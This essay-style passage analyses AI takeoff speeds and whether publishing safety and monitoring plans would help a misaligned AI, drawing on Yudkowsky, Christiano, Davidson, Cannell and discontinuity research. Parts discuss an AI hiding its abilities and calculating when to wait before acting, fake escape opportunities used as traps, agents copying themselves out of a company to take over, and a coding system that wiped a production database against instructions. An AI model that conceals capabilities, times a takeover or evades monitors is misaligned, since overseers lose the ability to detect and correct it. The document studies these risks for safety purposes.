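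The same calculation can give different answers for different documents. A general method for inspecting models has a large b, because many people can improve it, and a fairly low k, because a capable AI could guess much of it. The exact trigger for an investigation next month has a small b and a high k. Park resisted such fine distinctions because he thought researchers would misjudge the risk of individual posts, and that even a general idea could compromise later plans based on it. But his broader rule would sacrifice much more research, and the case for it depends on g being large.

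*Consider keeping your threat models private*, written in response to Hu's experiments, proposes a similar compromise for descriptions of what a dangerous AI might do. Most of that discussion would stay public, but a threat would be kept private if it is new, very hard to think of or especially horrific. The author worried that full secrecy would shut out researchers who don't work for major organisations.

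### The argument in 2026

The dispute returned in 2026 over much more detailed documents than the forum posts Park had in mind. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on severe risks, commits the company to publishing updated risk reports every three to six months. The reports describe how Anthropic gathers evidence, judges risks and responds to them, and the policy gives the level of AI progress that would trigger an alarm. A critic on LessWrong who had spent five years trying to catch malicious advertisers objected that nobody in that job would tell the culprits how they had been found. The critic wanted such details shared only with vetted organisations that were legally bound to keep them confidential.

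The critic called the problem a security weakness that would matter later, and did not claim that any current AI was an adversary of this kind. The analogy with fraud is reasonable for detection rules, but it assumes a fairly wide gap between AI that could exploit safety plans and AI that could do serious damage without them. A hidden rule can often stop fraudsters, but they can often get around it once they know it. The public reports also leave out some details, although the critic considered the remaining ones too revealing.

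In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR called for "total research transparency" as part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China to regulate advanced AI. Anyone would be able to see almost everything that an AI company's researchers can see, including training code, and run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

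The METR researcher had just led a study of the risk of losing control of AI at several companies. The team had to justify in advance how each question related to misalignment, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the information. A friend compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. With full transparency, outsiders could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about and check directly whether companies were following the rules.

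The post lists the loss of valuable trade secrets and of much of the American lead over China as downsides, but it doesn't discuss what a misaligned AI might learn from the research. That omission matters if the gap is wide, because publishing nearly everything would raise k for monitoring details that an AI could not have guessed. If the gap is narrow, the main danger is that companies will miss flaws in their own systems, and the METR researcher's experience is good evidence that outsiders currently know too little to find them.

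The two proposals are closer in practice than they sound. The METR researcher expects that society will probably have to settle for a more limited system of outside audits, but thinks these audits could still achieve a great deal. The critic of Anthropic's policy would also let vetted outsiders see the details, but worries somewhat about leaks. Auditors with that access could look for weaknesses in a monitoring plan without the company posting it online.

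## Why might AI cross the gap in one step?

If each new AI system is much better than the last, one release could be too weak to exploit the safety plans and the next strong enough to do serious damage without them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superhuman AI, has made the best-known case for sudden progress. In 2021 he debated it with Paul Christiano, who expected AI to become useful more gradually. Their views were closer than they sounded, because Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, and Yudkowsky agreed that going from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours or a couple of years.

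An argument for sudden progress may support Jay's claim that the gap is narrow (a small w), the claim that it lasts only a short time (a small T), or the claim that steps in capability are so large (a large s) that leading systems skip even a wide gap. If they skip a wide gap, published plans make little difference to them, even though Jay is wrong that the gap is narrow.

### Smooth on which measure?

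Yudkowsky accepts that some measure always improves gradually, but he objects that people pick that measure afterwards and that it may have little to do with the effects they care about. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although nobody can measure it well. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. The same tripling later takes it from 66 to 200 in a year, and society changes completely.

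Epoch AI's index could be misleading in the same way. If most of the ability to do harm appears within a couple of points, both thresholds could fall within one ordinary step, making the gap narrow on the index, as Jay thought. But a steep rise in that ability doesn't by itself bring the thresholds together, because an AI that knows the plans might reach it much earlier than one that doesn't.

Yudkowsky also expected the economy to give little warning. He thought regulation would keep much of AI's value out of the statistics, and said that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to output if approval takes most of the time. A misaligned AI might also hide what it can do. In another of Astral Codex Ten's examples, an AI's IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to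 build a superweapon, so it does best to hide its abilities for a year. These are good reasons not to rely on economic growth as a warning, but they don't change P or U. They only make it harder for people to notice that AI is in the gap, which would make it harder to learn from early failures, as Park hopes to do.

He also argues that an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it is sure it can hide everything, so people might see no small attempts before a large one. This could make the plans more useful to an AI than Jay assumed. A very able system might still worry about a monitor it has never heard of, and reading about the monitor could remove the last 5% of doubt.

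### One missing part

Yudkowsky argued that a design with 95% of the right ideas has far less than 95% of the effect. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AI might likewise lack a single component that makes all the others useful. For example, a system might be able to write code, find security holes and imitate people, but lose track of its aim after a few hours. Giving it a better memory might take only a small change to the design, but would make all those skills far more dangerous at once.

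His favourite precedent was human evolution. Astral Codex Ten notes that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. That increase took about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same share of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year, though the essay calls this comparison forced.

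Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies work directly on usefulness and would add any valuable component early if it were easy to add. This is a good reply about usefulness, but it is less convincing about skills that companies aren't trying to improve, such as evading a monitor. Christiano himself observed that features nobody is optimising often change rapidly.

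Gaining a missing general skill would take AI past P and U together, so this is an argument for a large step. It doesn't establish how far apart the two thresholds are. If AI instead lacks knowledge of a hidden check, the argument even supports Park, because the published plan would supply that knowledge and an AI without the plan might need far more ability to get past the check.

### New methods and old records

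A new method with much higher returns can also break a trend. Progress should usually speed up rather than jump when the new method overtakes the old one, because both were improving gradually. That would shorten the time AI spends in the gap without changing the gap's width.

Progress can jump when a new method can't be used for a task until it is already much better than the old one. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the first non-stop transatlantic flight this way. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the record-holding liners. Intercontinental missiles later broke the speed record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic for much the same reason. Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile jump by watching rocket speeds rise.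 An AI that was already excellent at hacking but couldn't yet work unsupervised for long might be like a fast aeroplane that lacked the range to cross the ocean.

Grace was reporting on AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020. The researchers traced 38 trends across 21 case studies, choosing subjects that seemed likely to contain jumps. For each new data point, they extrapolated the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the new value came. They counted a lead of ten years as a substantial discontinuity and a lead of 100 years as a large one. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the jump "robust".

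| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (10 years or more) | 88 | 20 |
| Large (100 years or more) | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points on average but 14% of total progress. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

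Nuclear weapons are the strongest example for Yudkowsky's view. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so here too, whether there was a jump depends on the measure. Jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures (4.6 per trend against 0.7). That gives some support to the worry that a dangerous skill could jump while overall usefulness grows smoothly.

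AI Impacts found no substantial jump in either of the two AI trends it studied, chess ratings and image recognition, but its cut-off for a substantial jump was ten years of progress. A chess program in 2008 was four years ahead of its trend, and the AlexNet image-recognition system was a few years ahead of its own. If leading systems would normally take 12 months to cross the gap, a system four years ahead of trend would almost certainly skip it.

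AI Impacts found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuous jump. If a jump puts an AI inside the gap, that might therefore be a sign that the next systems will move past it quickly.

### A hundred steps in a row

Long tasks can turn a small improvement into a large one. Suppose an AI gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is

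pᵗ.

The longest task it can complete half the time is then

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show how shrinking gains on short tests can still produce exponential growth in the length of the tasks a model can complete. The last column of the table drops the assumption that any error makes the whole task fail.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Success over 100 steps if the AI fixes 90% of its errors |
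|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | about 14 steps | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps | 99% |

An AI that improves by only about five percentage points on a test of single steps, from 95% to 99.9%, goes from nearly always failing the long task to nearly always completing it. This apparent jump may still take a long time, because the longest task the AI can complete has to grow 51-fold, or 5.7 doublings. That would take more than three years at the 207-day doubling time in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), or nearly two years at four months per doubling, assuming that the number of steps grows in line with the time a task takes people. AI would cross the gap in one step only if AI companies released very few systems during that period.

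The calculation also gives a width for the gap. Say some kind of damage takes 100 steps without the safety plans, and the plans let an AI skip 50 of them, because it no longer has to search for monitors and test what they detect. For an even chance of success it needs a reliability of 98.6% per step with the plans and 99.3% without. The gap is only 0.7 percentage points wide, which sounds like a point for Jay. But to get across, the AI has to halve its error rate, and that doubles the length of task it can do. In doublings,

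w = log₂(steps without the plans / steps with the plans).

At four months per doubling, this gap lasts four months. If the plans saved only ten of the 100 steps, it would last about 18 days, and if they saved 90, it would last 13 months. How long the gap lasts depends on the share of the work that the plans save. A long task narrows the gap in percentage points of reliability without making it shorter in time.

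Real errors are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words came in. Most models got the first step almost perfectly right, but without written reasoning even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes a model saw there, the more it made later, and using a larger model didn't fix this. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected.

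The same work includes an AI example of a new method. The task was to add up numbers from a list. DeepSeek-V3, which wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning, couldn't manage four steps in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. That is more than four doublings, enough to skip the eightfold gap imagined earlier. However, the task is very simple, and denying V3 any written working put it at a disadvantage.

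Correcting errors has the opposite effect and lets a less reliable system succeed. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that carried out a chain of 196 dependent tool calls, with repeated checks to make the arithmetic reliable. Repetition doesn't help with a step the model always gets wrong. *LEAD* (2026) found that a single such step made success practically impossible, even with a majority vote over many attempts. Getting past a secret monitor could be such a step. An AI can test faulty code repeatedly in private, but it may not get a second try after a monitor has caught it. The assumption that errors can't be corrected therefore fits best where knowing the safety plans would help most.

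Evidence from longer tasks also suggests a gentler curve than the one in the table. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The longest task it could do with 80% success would then be about a third as long as the longest it could do with 50% success. METR had measured it as only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord has since concluded that failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. If they decline at a rate in the middle of the range that later studies estimated for leading models, the success rates of 0.6%, 37% and 90% would become roughly 3%, 37% and 84%.

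However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same gentle curve even if the failure rate never declines within any task. A gradual average could therefore hide a steep rise on a particular task, including a harmful one.

### What became of "emergent" abilities?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked, such as multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words. Performance stayed at chance level until models reached a certain size, then rose rapidly. The same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities might arrive just as unexpectedly, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026).

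Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the choice of measure might be responsible. A test that accepts an answer only if every digit is correct repeats the many-steps calculation on a small scale. If a model's accuracy on each digit improves from 70% to 95%, its score on ten-digit answers rises from about 3% to 60%. Scoring each digit separately shows a much steadier rise.

Later work has mostly accepted this for some abilities but not all. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that several of the original jumps became gradual on continuous measures, and that people had begun to call an ability emergent merely because nobody had trained the model for it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Wei's group had itself said many abilities arise smoothly. But *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes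 abrupt changes even in small systems. The 2026 work on multi-hop reasoning found results consistent with sudden transitions, but in too few models to be sure. The textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested.

Schaeffer's argument is only partly comforting. Serious damage may be as all-or-nothing as the arithmetic test, since an attacker that gets nine-tenths of the way into a power grid hasn't cut any power. A smooth measure would help researchers see the change coming, but only if they had already picked the right component skills to measure. It would not be evidence that P and U are close together or far apart.

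### Chess, Go and the human range

MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, uses games to argue that AI spends little time at the level of top human professionals. Within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play in three days, starting with no knowledge of the game.

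In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, a critic objected to a stronger claim, that AI "vastly outstrips" people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. The critic thought this was false for chess, Go, mathematics, essays and programming. A defender admitted that the claim was hyperbole and estimated that the change had taken about 40 years in chess and eight in Go.

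Eight years is a low estimate because it counts from 2009, and Go programs were already better than human beginners by 1987, as Grace found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). They took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman. Chess programs took about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), going from beginner level in 1957 to a rating in 2006 higher than any person has ever had.

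MIRI and its critic can both be right, because they are talking about different parts of the human range. Go programs spent most of the time getting from beginner to professional level. If P were the level of a weak professional hacker and U the level of the best, the Go record would suggest a gap of about a year. Chess suggests a much longer one. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on average, so at that pace they would have taken some 16 years to go from 2,200, roughly professional level, to the human record of 2,882. A short crossing would not mean that the difference in skill was small, since a weak professional in either game would lose badly to the champion.

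Go may still be the best example of a jump in AI. Even Christiano estimated in 2021 that DeepMind's strongest Go program was probably about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously spent on Go, whereas spending on general AI is already large.

AlphaGo Zero's three days are a different kind of evidence, because they cover one training run and not the years of research behind it. If a run passed both P and U before anyone tested the model, developers would have no finished system in the gap. They could still save copies during training, so even a fast run could give them weaker versions to study.

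Another defender of *The Problem* argued that gradual progress wouldn't remove the main difficulty. The defender compared it to raising a dragon, where the owner has to work out from a harmless infant how to control an adult that can burn down the city, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. If there were two dozen relevant differences between harmless and dangerous AI, researchers might notice 12 early and foresee another six, which would leave six surprises. A critic replied that a change of conditions is not enough to predict failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic did agree that the danger is much greater if the AI is working against its overseers, because then whether they see a problem depends closely on whether the AI would succeed. The defender's argument doesn't depend on a narrow gap or a large step, so it would apply even if a dozen systems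 landed between P and U. It also gives researchers some reason to withhold the details of a test that they can fail only once.

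## Why might weaker systems show the danger first?

Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) on the grounds that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. Slightly less intelligent AI should therefore exist before incredibly intelligent AI does. He argued that it would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If so, weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time any AI could overwhelm humanity.

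The argument is partly economic. Christiano reasoned that if someone could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. A military rival could likewise spend less to get a smaller advantage sooner, then use it to seize the stronger project. With so much to gain, people probably wouldn't wait for the most powerful AI before building and using weaker ones.

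It's hard to dispute that worse versions usually come first. The claim that they have almost as much effect as the better ones is much less certain, and Yudkowsky attacked it with his example of a single missing part. "First" could also mean five years earlier or five days earlier. Christiano thought the argument had a great historical track record, but named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

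### Four years before one

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Astral Codex Ten notes that the same reasoning predicts an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

He counted a takeoff as fast if it failed this test, and he gave that a one-in-three chance. He had set the threshold so that a failure would be unlike any plausible historical precedent. He gave the more extreme takeoff that Yudkowsky imagined only a 10 to 20% chance.

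A takeoff that passes the test might not feel slow. The LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple case in which AI can replace human workers completely and its output triples every year. The table gives the numbers, with human output held at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
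| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 1 and year 5, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. The one-year doubling comes only after that, so this takeoff counts as slow. But in year 3, two years before the one-year doubling starts, the economy is just 10% larger than in year 1. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced half as much as people do. Total output would have grown by only about 50% over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast therefore depends on whether AI output grows by less or more than a factor of about three a year.

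### Small disasters before large ones

Christiano's argument was about what AI can do for its owners, but it extends to the harm AI can do. If progress is continuous, some system should be able to do recoverable damage before any system can do irreversible damage, so people would get a warning they could survive.

Write R for recoverable damage, such as a $1 billion cyberattack, and I for irreversible damage, such as a permanent loss of control. An AI that can do I can presumably also do R, so for AI systems that don't know the safety plans

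U(R) ≤ U(I).

This holds even in a fast takeoff. Continuous progress adds something only if the distance between the two thresholds is larger than the usual step from one leading system to the next. The number of leading systems that land between them is then about

[U(I) − U(R)] / s,

where s is the size of a step, as before.

This distance, the *warning range*, is different from the gap that Jay and Park argued about. The warning range compares two severities for AI systems with the same knowledge, while the gap compares an AI that knows the plans with one that doesn't, at the same severity. Christiano could therefore be right that there will be plenty of small disasters first, even if Jay is also right that knowing the plans makes little difference to any of them. A long warning range supports Park's idea of learning from failed attempts, because it allows some of the failures to be small.

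Publishing safety plans might shorten the warning range. An AI trying to take permanent control probably has to stay hidden much longer than one carrying out a single attack, so the plans could help it more. Nobody has measured any of the numbers in this example, but suppose that without the plans the thresholds are 150 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for R and 170 for I. If knowing the plans lowers the first by 3 points and the second by 12, the warning range shrinks from 20 points to 11. At 14 points a year, people would have nine months between the first possible small disaster and the first possible irreversible one, instead of 17. If the plans lowered both thresholds equally, the warnings would come earlier but the range would stay the same.

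### Would a misaligned AI wait?

A system that can do recoverable damage may choose not to. If it understands that a small attack would get it shut down, it has a reason to behave well until it can win outright. Visible damage would then jump from none to catastrophic, even though the system's ability grew gradually. This is the most serious objection to relying on early warnings, and Yudkowsky's example of an AI that can conceal only 95% of its actions is one version of it.

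Waiting has a price, though. Let p be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, p′ its chance if it acts later, and q the chance that it, or a successor with the same aims, is still around to try. If it cares only about succeeding, it should wait when

q × p′ > p.

If a system has a 5% chance of success now and would have a 50% chance in a year provided its aims survive, it does better to wait when the probability of survival is above 10%. AI companies retrain and replace their models every few months, so a system whose aims differ from its successor's might have little reason to wait. It might act despite the poor odds and fail where people can see it. But if each generation passes its aims on to the next, the probability of survival could be close to 1, and the system would risk almost nothing by waiting. The objection that dangerous systems will wait is therefore much stronger for a flaw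 that persists from model to model than for one that appears in a single training run.

To wait for the right moment, an AI must also recognise that its aims conflict with those of its developers, hide this and judge its own chances correctly. By Christiano's reasoning, an AI that deceives clumsily should appear before one that deceives well, and researchers might catch it. Yudkowsky accepted that the clumsy one would come first, perhaps by only two hours. He expected its operators either to be pleased that it avoided things they disliked, or to become alarmed, stop and fail to fix it while somebody else continued. So he and Christiano disagreed about how people would respond to a warning, as well as whether they would get one.

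Some systems will cause harm without any strategy, as the coding system did when it wiped a production database despite its instructions. I see no reason to expect careless systems to stop making mistakes just because a patient one could exist.

Accidents involving weaker systems would teach developers a good deal about AI that misbehaves carelessly, but less about AI that waits for a good opportunity. Developers also train away the misbehaviour they catch, so what remains is disproportionately the kind they can't catch.

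Researchers could try to get a waiting AI to act sooner by offering it a fake opportunity to escape or seize control. This works only if the AI can't tell that the opportunity is fake, and a patient AI that had read how researchers build these traps would be harder to fool. Slow progress and secrecy might therefore be more useful together.

Even a clear warning helps only if it makes someone stop. The EA Forum essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares AI with the fear that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That danger had an obvious threshold, so people knew which step to examine before taking it. The essay suggests that when capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without looking carefully at the risk. This argument rests on very few examples, but it weakens the hope that gradual progress will make people cautious.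 Christiano himself warned in 2018 that a slow takeoff would last only a few years, in a rapidly changing world, and that people could easily fail to handle it unless they prepared.

### Continuous can still be fast

Davidson's 2023 model shows how quickly AI could advance, without any jumps, from the point where it can do 20% of cognitive work to the point where it can do all of it. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that "can" here means the AI is clever enough. Companies might still have to adapt it to a particular job, and even a very clever AI would need a robot body to do plumbing.

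Davidson's central estimate was about three years. The table converts the estimates from orders of magnitude into multiples of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms).

| Case | Extra effective compute needed | Growth in effective compute per year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | about 3,000-fold | about 20-fold | about 3 years |
| Aggressive | about 10-fold | about 100-fold | about 6 months |
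| Conservative | about 100 million-fold | about 3-fold | about 16 years |

The simpler calculation that gave about five years assumed a slightly longer distance and implied slower growth. If each of Park's attempts took three months, researchers could make about 12 in the central case and two in the aggressive one. A three-year takeoff might also leave no time for a complete four-year doubling of output beforehand, so a model with no jumps could fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

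The estimated length of takeoff depends heavily on the starting point. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so research would already be moving quickly when AI could do 20% of jobs. If takeoff is instead measured from AI that can do 20% of AI research to AI that can do all of it, Davidson gave about a 10% chance that it would take less than one year, 30% less than three years and 70% less than ten. Davidson also assumed that training AI able to do every job would take an enormous amount of computing, and noted that takeoff would be significantly faster if it took less.

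Christiano described a similar acceleration when he debated Yudkowsky in 2021. AI might double the speed of AI research, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year. Christiano also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day that changed.

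### Measuring takeoff in physical technology

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are too vague to mark the start and end of a takeoff, and proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead. The baseline is the average pace of the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Suppose AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields by 2028. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the baseline pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

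On the fast view, AI improves itself through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology changes little until then, but afterwards AI produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't accelerate this way until machines also automate the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. People would see physical changes before AI had fully automated science, though the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will speed up research only modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

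This is a good measure of the stakes, because a six-month lead in AI matters far more if it becomes a lead of centuries in weapons. It may also be relevant to the threshold for extinction, since an AI that wiped out humanity would need some way to keep its own hardware running. But it gives little warning in a fast takeoff, because the physical signs come after the AI has become superhuman.

### What Christiano changed and what he kept

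By November 2026, Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, expected very rapid progress. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by calling an AI takeover a high risk within three years. He heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

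A week later his warning was more urgent. In the interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he described "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months" and confirmed that he meant AI taking over or disempowering humanity. He put the chance over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers didn't slow down to take precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. His older one-in-three estimate was for a different question, whether takeoff would be fast whenever it came.

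Christiano's dates have changed the most. In an earlier interview with Patel, he gave "relatively modest timelines" (the show notes' phrase) of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his mind after AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and after METR published new findings on the pace of AI progress.

His new view also probably implies a fast takeoff by his old test. If superintelligence arrives within a year, world output won't have time for a four-year doubling first, unless superintelligence takes years to affect the economy. He had never ruled out a fast takeoff, but he had forecast that it was the less likely outcome.

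Christiano kept much of his underlying picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds it remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016, apart from the timing. His main short-term worry is that AI is automating its own development, the acceleration he described to Yudkowsky. His evidence also comes from weaker systems that have already done impressive things, as one would expect from his 2018 argument. He is less confident that anyone will act on such signs. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong, and saw very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth".

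*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how Christiano thinks a takeover could happen. A group of AI agents inside a company takes control of the company and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of superhuman copies then take over internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Christiano stressed that the timing is highly uncertain. This scenario doesn't need centuries of progress in materials or robotics, so Cotra's measure might barely move before people lost control.

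Other forecasters who take the danger seriously disagree about how near it is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks humanity could lose control during 2027 but calls this unlikely, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Christiano's one-in-three estimate covers a single year, so it is much closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Erdil's.

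To learn by trial and error, Park's researchers need to be able to stop when they see signs of failure, but Christiano thinks stopping could do great harm while companies' security is weak. If a company paused for safety, an adversary might steal its models or methods and carry on. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep those algorithms secure. He estimates that fixing security would take at least months, possibly six to 12, and thinks AI might become able to overthrow a government in about the same time.

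## Does the need for computing power keep progress slow?

Park's case for a slow takeoff relied on Jacob Cannell, an engineer who thinks an AI's intelligence depends mainly on how much compute goes into its training. Christiano's fear of a takeover within a year is hard to reconcile with this view, unless AI companies already have enough chips or better software can substitute for new ones.

### How close is the brain to its limits?

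In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell compares the brain with the physical limits of computing. If the brain uses a million times more energy than it needs, engineers who matched it could hope for another millionfold improvement in hardware. That might take two decades at the usual pace of chip progress, or much less if AI designed the chips. But if the brain is already near the limits, most of the possible hardware improvement will have happened by the time AI reaches human level, leaving little to drive a sudden takeoff.

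The limits come from thermodynamics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 0.018 electronvolts. Cannell points out that a switch using so little energy would be wrong half the time, and that a reliable one needs about 1 electronvolt.

Cannell then estimated the least energy the brain's computation could use. Sending reliable signals along its wiring would need about 1 watt. Its synapses, the connections between neurons, do something like multiplication at up to eight bits of precision, which would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so he put it within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. He thought the GPUs of 2021 (the chips that train most AI) were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limit.

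Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Cannell thinks this slowness is efficient too. A brain running at chip speed would use 10 megawatts and, at its present size, would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

The argument also assumes that no radically better learning method exists. If so, most further gains must come from scale. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell argued that evolution found the same general learning method several times and that AI researchers have now rediscovered it. He considers the human brain a scaled-up primate brain that is about three times larger and learns for about three times longer, and he argued that this tenfold increase in training was enough for language to emerge.

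Cannell argues that it is "possible but unlikely" for one system to become orders of magnitude more intelligent within hours or days. He doesn't conclude that AI will stop at human level. He expects it to transform the economy and thinks it might drive humanity to extinction by slowly outcompeting people.

### What the brain's efficiency leaves out

DaemonicSigil's LessWrong post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's energy calculation. But even if Cannell's figures are right, they don't rule out a fast takeoff.

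Evolution had to build a brain that a person could carry, feed and keep cool, but a data center doesn't have these limits. In a reply to Cannell's 2023 essay, the commenter habryka said a superintelligence could just make a brain the size of a factory. A one-gigawatt power station could run 100 million brains at 10 watts each. Even if a computer needed 1,000 watts to match one brain, the station could run a million of them. Another commenter had compared birds with jet planes. A bird may use less energy per mile, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. Cannell accepted that energy would not be the tightest constraint on early AGI, though he expected energy to become a larger share of the cost.

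Physical efficiency is also a poor guide to software efficiency, which *Brain Efficiency* mostly sets aside. A program that sorts a million names by comparing every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons, while a well-designed one needs about 20 million. The second program is about 25,000 times more efficient on the same chip, although each operation uses the same amount of energy.

One reader of Cannell's follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, asked why AI couldn't gain whatever set Einstein's brain apart from an average one, since that took no extra compute. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability. He added that about 100 billion people have lived, so if much better brains were possible, there should have been a few people 10 or 100 times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. This is some evidence about how far human brains vary, but weaker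 evidence about designs that evolution couldn't reach by small changes.

Another reader asked whether animal brains are efficient too. If they are, humans far surpassed chimpanzees in ability even though chimpanzee brains were already efficient. Cannell replied that language let human brains pool their knowledge, and that this could happen only once. But people pool knowledge badly. Much of what a great engineer knows is lost when the engineer dies, whereas an AI company can copy a trained model completely.

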